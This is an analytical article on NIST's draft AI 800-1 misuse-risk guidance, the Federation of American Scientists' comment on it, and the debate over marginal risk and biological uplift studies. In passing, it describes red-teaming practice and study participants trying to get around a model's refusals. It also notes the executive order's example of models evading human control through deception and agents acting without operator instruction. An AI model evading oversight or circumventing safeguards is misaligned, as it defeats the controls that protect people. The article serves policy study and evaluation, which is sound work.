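# The Federation of American Scientists' comment on NIST AI 800-1, the draft US guidance on AI misuse risk

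## The draft guidance and the consultation on it

NIST AI 800-1 is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build large AI models. It covers misuse risk, which is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. No final version has appeared. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-partisan policy organisation, welcomed the first draft in a public comment and asked for three changes: a broader way of measuring misuse risk, firmer and more consistent wording on halting development, and more safeguards (measures that make a model harder to misuse) while developers are still building a model.

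### Origins and scope

The guidance originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines that would enable AI developers to run red-teaming tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also called for guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of what the order termed dual-use foundation models. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside NIST that the Commerce Department announced two days after the order, wrote the guidance. Its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covers much more than red-teaming, which is the subject of only one of its 21 practices.

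A model has to meet several conditions to count as a dual-use foundation model under the order:

- Its developers trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
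- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for people without expertise to develop, obtain or use weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear); finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, which would make powerful cyberattacks possible; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model with such an ability meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

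AISI adopted this definition but limited its guidance to deliberate misuse, which excludes bias, discrimination, hallucination and accidents. The order's third example therefore fits poorly, since a model that escaped human control by itself would not be misused by anyone. The size condition also excludes many smaller, specialised models that AISI concedes in an endnote are open to harmful misuse. These include some image generators, even though AISI's list of misuses includes generating child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent.

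The draft guidance is for a model's initial developers, because they have the most influence over what the model can do, who can access it and which safeguards it has. A cloud company that leads the deployment of someone else's model takes on part of the responsibility. AISI acknowledges that downstream developers, auditors, civil society groups and government agencies also matter, but did not write the first draft for them.

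NIST released the draft on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order, and described its contents as voluntary best practices in the announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. AISI adds that some practices may not suit every context and that developers may reach the same ends by other means. They can then document the alternative in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well. AISI also warns that even full adoption cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

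### The structure of the first draft

AISI begins the draft with seven reasons why misuse risk is hard to measure. These include the lack of effective techniques for judging safeguards under real-world conditions and the difficulty of imitating an attacker who may have more time, better infrastructure or rarer expertise than the testers. The rest of the guidance is organized by objectives, which are outcomes to aim for. Each objective has numbered practices, the steps that can help a developer achieve it. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to carry it out well and suggested documentation that a developer could share with the public or selected parties as evidence of what it did.

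These are the seven objectives, with the main things that the practices under them ask of a developer:

1. Anticipate potential misuse risk. The developer draws up threat profiles, each of which describes who might misuse the model, for what task and with which of its capabilities. It assesses the impact of each and estimates the model's capabilities before building it.
2. Establish plans for managing misuse risk. The developer sets a risk threshold, the level of misuse risk that it considers unacceptable, for each threat profile, and writes a roadmap for staying below it.
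3. Manage the risks of model theft. The developer works out who might steal the model and maintains security to match, with protections against its own insiders.
4. Measure misuse risk. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and has red teams try to exploit them.
5. Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models. The developer assesses each planned release, puts proportionate safeguards in place and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is within its tolerance.
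6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment. The developer monitors for misuse, prepares for incidents, protects employees who report problems and pays bounties to researchers who find vulnerabilities.
7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk. The developer publishes regular reports and shares verified cases of misuse with AI incident databases.

Each developer, not AISI, sets the threshold for unacceptable risk, and may weigh the model's benefits against the risk when doing so. The draft has two appendices, a glossary and a table of example safeguards. FAS's third request concerns the table.

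Practice 4.2, on red teams, shows how detailed the guidance is. For example, before a developer concludes that a criminal group is unlikely to get useful help with cyberattacks from its model, AISI recommends that it verify that an adequately resourced red team can't get that help under realistic deployment conditions. If the real task is too dangerous to attempt, the team can try a safe proxy task that is similar enough to support a conclusion. The developer should set the team's goal in advance, give it incentives to reach that goal, and rely on independent outside experts who have no reason to be lenient.

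Most of the remaining recommendations address the problem that a failed attack in such a test proves little if the red team was less capable than real attackers. AISI therefore recommends that the developer compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. If criminals could spend six months on an attack and the red team had three weeks, the developer has to account for that gap when interpreting the result. It can also compensate by giving the team extra access, making the task easier or splitting it into pieces. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could. AISI also suggests legal protection for the testers, such as a waiver of the model's terms of service.

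Two recommendations concern when a red team's result applies. The developer should find the minimum access the red team needs to succeed, which could range from limited queries through an API (the interface outside software uses to reach a model) to possession of the model's code and parameters. It should also state how long it expects the result to hold, because ways of getting around safeguards become public over time.

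The suggested documentation for Practice 4.2 consists of the red team's goal; its composition, expertise, resources and timeline; its results at different levels of access; and a summary of the strategies it tried. An outsider could use this to judge how much it means when a developer reports that its red team failed. The outsider would still have to decide what resources are adequate, because AISI gives no figure.

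### FAS and the industry commenters

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded FAS in 1945. By 2024 it was writing regularly to NIST about AI. In its comment FAS notes that it belongs to AISI's research consortium and had given feedback on NIST's Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion guide to the risks of systems that generate text and images. Earlier in 2024 it had answered a NIST request for information about the executive order, writing mostly about Responsible Scaling Policies and Preparedness Frameworks. These are voluntary policies in which leading AI companies set out risk thresholds and the measures that go with them. FAS regards AI 800-1 as a more standardised and comprehensive version of what those companies began.

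FAS gives its highest praise to the records that AISI suggests for every practice under every objective, which it judges "more thorough in advancing transparency than any comparable guidance to date." FAS argues that documenting decisions helps a company govern itself and gives outside auditors something to examine. The argument is sound but limited, because developers can choose whether to keep these records and which ones to share. FAS closes its comment by saying that voluntary guidance cannot replace policy and regulation.

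FAS also welcomes Practice 6.4, on safe harbors for outside safety researchers. A developer who adopts this practice publishes a policy on how to report vulnerabilities, and commits not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the policy. Without that commitment, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may be breaking its terms of service. FAS had already published a proposal to write this protection into law, which would bind developers who don't adopt it voluntarily.

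FAS also approves of the guidance's coverage of a model's whole lifecycle. Developers who follow the guidance start estimating a model's dangerous capabilities before building it (Practice 1.3) and keep monitoring for misuse after release (Objective 6). FAS calls the red-team practice "particularly robust" and likes the firm position on theft in Objective 3, under which a developer who relies on keeping a model confidential should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough. It also credits AISI with being candid about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI states in Practice 5.1 that sharing the parameters can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse.

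The last strength FAS lists is the margin of safety in Practice 5.3. AISI suggests that developers consider leaving a margin between the risk they estimate at release and the most risk they will tolerate, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The margin is meant to account for what attackers learn after release, which can make the original estimate too low.

Three industry bodies also responded to the first draft, and they represent rather different interests:

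- The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that its member companies fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so it speaks for several of the developers to whom AISI addressed the guidance.
- The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, which provide or use digital content in fields such as academic publishing. It sent its letter, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), on the day of the deadline.
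- The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, brings together companies, universities and research organisations that favour open AI development. The AI Alliance has since written that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

### From the second draft to December 2026

Comments on the first draft closed on 9 September 2024. AISI published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and asked for comments on it by 15 March. According to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society had sent feedback on the first draft. The second draft is longer and has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cybersecurity. It also puts more weight on marginal risk, the misuse risk that a model adds to what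 existing tools make possible. The FAS comment predates the second draft, and its criticisms refer to the July 2024 text.

Five days after the second draft came out, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance. The guidance may still have had some legal basis, because the Federal Register notice, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), cites both the order and the section of the US Code that sets out NIST's general functions as authority for the consultation. When NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, it left the invitation to comment and the March deadline in place.

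In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems. FedScoop, a federal technology policy news outlet, interpreted the new name as a turn away from "safety" and towards rapid development, but expected the body's main role to stay more or less the same. The consortium to which FAS belonged also dropped "safety" from its name. The American National Standards Institute reported in *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) that the group had become the NIST AI Consortium, with a focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

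In 2026 the federal government began to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). By October CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

As of early December 2026, AI 800-1 seems to have stopped at its second draft. AISI's old *Guidelines* page, which NIST last updated on 17 January 2025, lists that draft and nothing later. NIST has not finished the document or, as far as its website shows, formally withdrawn it.

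The center has continued to write voluntary guidance on related subjects. In October 2026 it jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document lists ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define these incidents as significant actions that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an adversary, so they are almost the opposite of misuse. NIST's first public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November 2026, is closer to the subject of AI 800-1. It covers how to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance at a task when an AI model helps them. Comments are due by 22 February 2027.

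## How to measure misuse risk

FAS's first request was for a fuller socio-technical approach, in which a developer judges risk from the people and institutions around a model as well as from the model's test results. The request mainly concerns Objective 4, on measuring misuse risk. FAS credits AISI with some of this already, since the draft covers social factors, various kinds of attacker and the danger of causing harm through the tests themselves. It then asks for more:

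- Developers should distinguish absolute risk, which is all the misuse risk that a model poses in a given setting, from marginal risk, and measure both.
- They should consider available affordances, the tools, access and resources through which a model can affect the world.
- They should add qualitative evaluation to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with scores.
- They should explore misuse scenarios in a more structured way and involve a wider range of people, particularly those with lived experience of the harms in question.
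- AISI should acknowledge how hard all this is to carry out, and suggest ways of coping.

FAS is vaguer about the first item than about the others. It lists the missing distinction between absolute and marginal risk as a gap in the draft, but then recommends that developers assess absolute *capabilities* together with affordances. A capability is something a model can do, but the risk also depends on who would use it, how often, and what might stop them.

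### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute and marginal risk can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a new model is good at writing phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or passwords. A thousand criminals would each use it for one attack a year, 20% of the attacks would succeed, and each success would cost the victim $50,000. The model's absolute risk in this setting is therefore 200 successful attacks and $10 million in losses a year. Without the new model, the same criminals would use older models and ready-made phishing kits, and 19% of their attacks would succeed. That would still mean 190 successful attacks and $9.5 million in losses, so the new model's marginal risk is 10 successful attacks and $500,000 a year.

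The $500,000 is the most harm the developer could prevent by withholding the model, because the criminals would go back to their old tools. If the model is very useful to everyone else, that is a fairly strong argument for releasing it. The $10 million is the harm that criminals would do using the developer's own system. The developer can use it to estimate how much abuse its monitoring staff should expect to see and how many criminals they might identify and report.

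FAS takes the idea of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that evaluators should compare open models with closed models and existing technologies. In cybersecurity, for instance, an evaluator would consider both how far an open model could automate the search for vulnerabilities and which security tools and practices already exist.

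FAS was only partly right that the first draft left this out. AISI doesn't use the terms "marginal risk" or "absolute risk" there, but under Practice 1.2 it recommends that developers estimate how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor", such as other models and digital tools. This describes marginal risk, and AISI's endnote cites the same paper by Kapoor and colleagues. Developers would also estimate the impact of a successful attack and how often attackers might try, which would give them much of what they need to work out the absolute risk.

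The FAS comment does not discuss Practice 1.2. Its criticism is fairer as a criticism of Objective 4, which covers the testing. There, AISI suggests comparing the new model with a "proxy model", an existing model with known misuse risks, mainly so that the developer can skip some separate tests of the new one. AISI does not suggest measuring how well an attacker would do without a model.

### Industry's reasons for marginal risk

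The Frontier Model Forum (2024) did notice Practice 1.2, welcomed the comparison, and asked AISI to clarify whether it meant marginal risk. The Forum argued that search engines can also retrieve dangerous information, so an evaluator needs to know how much more an AI system provides. It considered marginal risk appropriate for major threats to public safety and critical infrastructure. In a footnote, it allowed that absolute risk may suit societal harms better. With bias, for example, it thought that whether a system is biased at all matters more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. Bias is outside the scope of AI 800-1, so the Forum's reasoning would make marginal risk the right measure for most of what the guidance covers.

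SIIA (2024) was more concerned with open-weight models. It quoted a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, that recommends considering marginal risk so that open-weight models do not face unduly stricter limits than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. SIIA also wanted AISI to vary its practices according to a model's openness. In Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), researchers at Stanford University similarly asked AISI to affirm that its guidelines should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk."

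FAS wanted marginal risk as a second measurement, to give a fuller picture. SIIA and the Stanford researchers treat it more as a burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to restrict an open model must show that it adds risk. Marginal risk is normally the smaller of the two measurements, so a developer who looks only at marginal risk will find fewer reasons to hold a model back. The companies behind the Forum and SIIA stand to benefit from this, but that doesn't weaken the search-engine argument.

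### Marginal risk in the second draft

AISI gave marginal risk more weight than FAS had asked for. In the second draft's scope section, AISI states that the document applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", which it calls marginal risk. Under Practice 1.3, which replaces the old Practice 1.2, developers assess this risk against a baseline of the tools attackers already have. NIST listed the marginal-risk framework among the draft's key updates, but described the change as a clarification.

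AISI gives absolute risk less prominence, covering it mainly in an appendix on measurement. There, AISI separates tests of a model's absolute performance on realistic tasks from tests that only compare the model with another model or a human. Absolute performance is close to the "absolute capabilities" in FAS's recommendation, but testing it does not measure total harm.

The cybersecurity appendix gives an example of how to calculate misuse risk. A developer first estimates the baseline, which is the current cost of a given kind of cyberattack. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many, and the cost rises to 1.25 times the baseline. AISI counts only the increase, 0.25 times the baseline, as the model's misuse risk. It warns that the real effect is unlikely to be so linear,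 because each extra target may be harder to break into, or attacks that are cheaper to carry out may attract more attackers.

### The case against marginal risk alone

Marginal risk can stay low for every model while total risk keeps rising. In the phishing example, suppose each new model adds $500,000 a year to the losses criminals could cause with earlier models, and every developer accepts any increase under $1 million. Ten new models would all pass, but together they would raise potential annual losses from $9.5 million to $14.5 million. The second draft is vulnerable to this problem because, under Practice 1.3, AISI counts existing models among the alternative tools in the baseline.

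A low estimate of marginal risk can also go out of date. If the police shut down the phishing kits and other developers improved their safeguards, perhaps only 5% of attacks would succeed without the new model. Its marginal risk would then rise from $500,000 to $7.5 million, although the model had not changed. The developer could still restrict access if it offered the model through an API, but not if it had published the parameters.

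For some kinds of misuse, the comparison seems irrelevant. Hardly anyone would accept releasing an image generator without safeguards because others can already produce child sexual abuse material, even if one more might add little risk. AI 800-1 covers this misuse, and the Forum's reasoning about bias applies to it fairly well.

The reply is that absolute risk is a poor guide to whether a developer should release a model. By that measure, search engines and email might look unacceptable. Withholding the phishing model would prevent 10 of 200 attacks but deprive every legitimate user of it. To address the rising total, developers could fix the baseline at a certain date instead of raising it with each release. AISI does not recommend this, though under Practice 1.3 it advises developers to update their estimates when society becomes more or less vulnerable to a harm.

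This reply is convincing about release decisions, at least where criminals have good substitutes, but it is a weaker reason for not recording absolute risk at all. To express marginal risk as an amount of harm, a developer already needs rough estimates of how many attackers there are and how much damage each could do, so calculating absolute risk takes little extra work. FAS seems right that developers should have both absolute and marginal estimates.

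### Available affordances

Under Practice 1.3 of the first draft, a developer estimates a planned model's capabilities by comparing it with existing models. FAS objected that AISI gave little direction on how to do this. Two equally capable models can pose different risks if one has more affordances, or ways to act on the world, so FAS suggested evaluating how a system's capabilities change with different interfaces, sources of information and actuators (devices that turn commands into physical movement).

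The effect on marginal risk can be large. If the phishing model could also look up its targets and send the emails, each criminal might manage three attacks a year instead of one. Even if the emails were no better written and the success rate stayed the same, annual losses would rise to $30 million, and the marginal risk would rise from $500,000 to $20.5 million.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) made nearly the same request in its response to the first draft, and also used the phrase "available affordances". It recommended assessing both a model's absolute capabilities and its capabilities with tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out multi-step tasks.

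AISI had covered part of this in the first draft. In Practice 4.1, it recommended that developers assess what an attacker could achieve with the model's parameters and the ability to combine the model with other tools. The Stanford researchers wanted AISI to extend that recommendation to every way of improving a model's performance during use, including better prompts. Stanford HAI cited a study in which changing only the prompt's format changed a language model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. A developer who tests a model in only one format could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

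The second draft covers affordances in more detail, though not by that name. Under Practice 4.1, AISI now recommends testing a model as part of a larger system and getting the best performance out of it with prompts, scaffolding or further training. The measurement appendix lists test settings ranging from plain questions and answers to software tools, a whole computer and physical environments, where the model might control a drone or advise someone in a laboratory.

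The comparison FAS complained about changed less. Under the new Practice 1.1, developers collect more evidence about similar models, such as how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. But AISI does not tell developers to allow for differences in the tools those models can use.

### Qualitative evaluation and the choice of experts

FAS supports its request about qualitative evaluation by citing Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who argue that quantitative benchmarks are important but not enough to establish whether a system is safe. They divide evaluation into layers and suggest adding qualitative assessments, particularly at the layers of human interaction (what happens when people use a system) and systemic impact (its effects on wider society). For example, a benchmark might show that a model writes persuasive scam emails, but an evaluator would have to observe or interview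 people to find out why they fall for the emails, or whether they have stopped trusting genuine messages from their bank.

In Practice 1.3 of the second draft, AISI recommends considering both quantitative and qualitative assessments of likelihood and impact, "if possible". This is narrower than FAS's request because it applies only to the risk assessment a developer makes before building the model. The measurement appendix comes closer to the request, with examples that include experts judging a model's answers against a rubric, conversations between the model and human participants, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people. In the cybersecurity appendix, AISI says evaluations based on expert judgment may be useful for exploring risks but less suited to comparing models.

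FAS does not give an example of someone with relevant lived experience. A victim of fake intimate images would presumably qualify, and might know things that a technical tester would miss, such as how the perpetrator obtained the original photographs or why a website was slow to remove the fakes. The Frontier Model Forum also asked AISI to say more about expertise, but it had scientists in mind, such as microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience for threats that involve synthetic biology. A developer could consult both groups, though the Forum's suggestion is easier to turn into a hiring requirement.

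AISI's second draft moved slightly towards FAS's position. Practice 4.2 lists "diversity of perspectives" as one factor in choosing a red team, along with expertise, independence and the absence of conflicting incentives. The main criterion is still the team's ability to succeed at its task, and the draft does not mention lived experience. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked AISI in its comment on the second draft to make clear that relevant experts include social scientists, who could study how people typically create and spread abusive images.

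NIST did more to meet FAS's wish for a more structured treatment of misuse scenarios. Under the new Practice 1.2, developers break each scenario down into the chain of tasks an attacker would have to complete, and work out how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task.

### The difficulty of measurement

FAS expected developers to have trouble making benchmarks reflect real misuse, keeping them current, and using the scores to make decisions. For the last problem, it cited an OpenAI experiment on biological risk. AISI's first draft had already opened with a list of such difficulties, but FAS also asked for help with them, such as joint industry work on benchmarks or frameworks for testing at scale. SIIA wanted AISI to go further and label a practice "aspirational" wherever no technical guidance for it existed.

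In the second draft, AISI concedes in a footnote that the state of the science may not allow some objectives to be fully met. Under Practice 4.1, it advises developers to allow for the fact that some measurement methods are immature. It encourages organisations to collaborate but does not set out a joint programme for building benchmarks.

### Credit for the changes

FAS cannot take sole credit for these changes. NIST did not name the experts who had sent feedback or say which comments led to which changes. The AI Alliance states that NIST adopted many of its recommendations but does not say which ones. CDT recognised several of its themes in the second draft, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes changes in line with its earlier feedback.

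Marginal risk had particularly wide support. FAS, the Forum, SIIA and the Stanford researchers all raised it. NTIA published its report four days after the first draft came out, and AISI cites that report and Kapoor and colleagues in the endnote to its new statement of scope. AISI's wish to agree with NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, may explain the change as well as any public comment does. FAS also made two requests that these other commenters did not: measuring absolute risk alongside marginal risk, and involving people with lived experience. AISI adopted neither in full.

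## Evidence on biological misuse

FAS makes no separate biosecurity requests in its comment and cites a biological experiment only once, at the end of its recommendations on measuring misuse risk. In the experiment, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4, then its leading model, could help people find the information needed for a biological attack. FAS recommends following the study's use of human participants, and also cites the study as evidence that it is hard to turn a measured effect into a risk threshold. FAS did other work on biosecurity in 2024, but that work is not part of this comment.

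### OpenAI's experiment

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with model access had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with access had the ordinary version, and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. Researchers have since run larger and more realistic studies.

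Each participant completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to the release of an agent. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, designed the tasks so that the answers would not form a plan for any particular weapon. Its experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

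Access to GPT-4 raised the mean accuracy score by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. The model did not make participants noticeably faster or more innovative, and they did not find the tasks easier. The experts' larger gains are hard to interpret because the experts had both more knowledge and a less restricted model than the students.

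None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because of how OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, two or three of them would probably look significant at the usual 5% level. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.1% if all 50 count. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

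### Why OpenAI could not set a threshold

OpenAI wanted the test to serve as a "tripwire" to show when a model needed more caution, so it had to know how large an improvement would be dangerous. It tried treating an accuracy score of 8 as the level of concern, and found that more participants reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though these increases weren't statistically significant either. The choice of 8 was a judgment, since in principle only a score of 10 meant that a participant had got the whole step right.

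A more basic problem is that the scores measured what people could write down, and a lack of information may not be what stops most attackers. Participants found dangerous material online more easily than OpenAI had expected, yet bioterrorism has been rare. OpenAI concluded that attackers were more likely to be limited by laboratory access and practical expertise.

The risk added by a model's help with planning depends on whether the attacker can carry out the plan, which matters when setting a threshold. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of producing a sound plan from 50% to 60%. If the attacker has a 1% chance of carrying out the plan, the overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 0.6%. If that chance is 50%, the overall chance rises from 25% to 30%. A written test would give the same result in both cases, although the increase in risk is 50 times larger in the second. For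 this reason, OpenAI expected the dangerous level of information access to change as the technology for putting information into practice became easier to obtain.

OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Significance tests mainly protect against false alarms, but for a tripwire, missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. With only 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that GPT-4 was safe. FAS concluded that the field needed more research on setting thresholds, but did not suggest a threshold itself.

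### Requests from biosecurity experts and industry

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), made the kind of detailed biosecurity requests that FAS did not. It asked NIST to:

- state that the guidance covers large biological AI models, which work with biological data such as protein sequences;
- add a section on these models, or mark which practices apply to them;
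- tell developers to give priority to risks that could lead to a pandemic;
- cover accidental harm as well, or make clear in the title that the guidance concerns only deliberate misuse.

The Center argued that some biological models already met the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its main example was ESM3, a family of protein models with up to 98 billion parameters. ESM3 clearly meets the definition's size condition, but the evidence that it performs well at dangerous tasks is weaker. The Center noted that the developers had removed some virus data before training the openly released version, which suggests that they had considered misuse. It also acknowledged that nobody had published a study of how much such models add to misuse risk.

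The Center's case for separate guidance on biological models is stronger. A red team testing a chatbot usually looks for dangerous information that experts already have, but testing a biological model might create new dangerous information. Confirming that a design was harmful could also require risky laboratory work. The Center therefore wanted developers to use harmless substitutes in such tests, protect the results with good cybersecurity and decide in advance what they would publish.

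The request about pandemics addresses part of the threshold problem. The Center thought that testing a model for every biological harm was impossible, and that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" was too vague. Agreement on which harms matter most would make results easier to compare, but developers would still need to decide how much uplift is too much.

The Frontier Model Forum asked whether AISI meant scientific expertise when it recommended consulting outside experts. The Forum also warned that publishing the operational details of safety tests could help attackers, and suggested releasing some test questions while keeping others private.

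### Appendix D of the second draft

AISI added a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse, Appendix D, to the second draft. It names only four of the guidance's seven objectives: identifying misuse risk (Objective 1), planning to manage it (Objective 2), measuring it (Objective 4) and mitigating it before deployment (Objective 5). It has no separate sections on theft, monitoring after release or disclosure, although AISI gives some advice on each.

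Under Objective 1, developers consider different kinds of attackers, such as a lone actor with little expertise or an organised group with some funding. They then ask which barriers a model might lower. AISI divides barriers into technical ones, such as a lack of laboratory skill, operational ones, such as a lack of equipment, and motivational ones, such as the belief that an attack would be too difficult. It expects models to help more with technical barriers than with operational ones. This fits OpenAI's finding that information alone is not enough.

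In response to the Forum's question about expertise, AISI considers a group of experts most valuable when its members cover both the relevant science and security. Government agencies know more about real threats and can give developers suitable threat profiles. To protect sensitive information, AISI suggests that developers consider sharing detailed scenarios and risk estimates with only a limited group.

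AISI describes four types of measurement test: automated question sets, tasks on which evaluators grade the model's advice, open-ended assessment by experts, and uplift studies. It considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment as evidence of real-world capability, and considers laboratory studies the most comprehensive type of uplift study. As with red-teaming, it favours replacing dangerous tasks with harmless ones.

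Much of the advice on uplift studies addresses weaknesses in OpenAI's experiment. AISI recommends using samples large enough to rule out effects of a concerning size, choosing participants whose expertise matches that of the attackers under study, and testing their skill at the start. Laboratory studies should allow time for several attempts, because people often improve after failing. Developers should also look closely at the best performers, since a few highly successful people could pose a serious risk even if the average improvement is small. When tests conflict, AISI advises developers to err on the side of caution, which partly addresses OpenAI's concern about missed dangers.

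Appendix D does not set a threshold for what size of effect is concerning, so a developer has to choose one before following its advice on sample size. AISI acknowledges that differences in attackers' skills make it hard to infer actual risk from a model's performance on a task, and that there are few past attacks from which to estimate a baseline. Developers combine safeguards until the risk is acceptable to their own organisation, and the main text of the second draft no longer asks them to set risk thresholds.

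AISI instead offers a rough classification of model capabilities by the balance between their legitimate and harmful uses, and suggests stricter access controls as the potential for harm grows. Capabilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse might require only an identity check and monitoring. For those with important uses but a serious potential for harm, a developer might also verify that the user belongs to a recognised institution. The classification covers how to restrict a dangerous capability, but doesn't define how capable a model must be before it needs the restriction.

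### The replies of March 2025

In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center, Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) welcomed Appendix D but found the guidance still focused on language models. AISI had excluded specialised biological models, even though it listed the design of new agents among the threats. Hanke and colleagues thought specialised models were the most likely source of that threat. They repeated the Center's request that the guidance cover the largest ones, and asked for tests of whether a general-purpose model could help a non-expert use them.

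Hanke and colleagues also asked for changes to the appendix. They wanted developers to measure how well their safeguards work, for example by giving different groups in an uplift study versions of the model with different levels of protection. They wanted AISI to discourage tests on dangerous, transmissible agents more firmly, and to give accidental harm more than the single sentence it had in the advice on threat profiles. They also asked AISI to link safeguards to levels of risk or harm, which would have moved the guidance closer to having thresholds.

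The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a non-profit partnership of public and private organisations, was more satisfied. It called the appendix "reasonable and thorough" and suggested only that AISI match its table of dangerous tasks with methods for evaluating them. But EBRC also warned that the most threatening models, such as specialised biological design tools, might fall outside the guidance. It wanted AISI to work on these with scientists in a parallel effort, whereas Johns Hopkins wanted AI 800-1 to cover the largest biological models.

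### Uplift studies since OpenAI's

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether AI helps people with actual laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers turned off.

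Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The models date from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the much more capable ones available in December 2026.

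Computer-based tests can give much larger estimates of uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, because answering questions about biology is different from doing it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study.

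The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect uplift to risk by surveying forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. OpenAI lacked this kind of conversion, but it rests on the forecasters' judgment, not on observed outbreaks.

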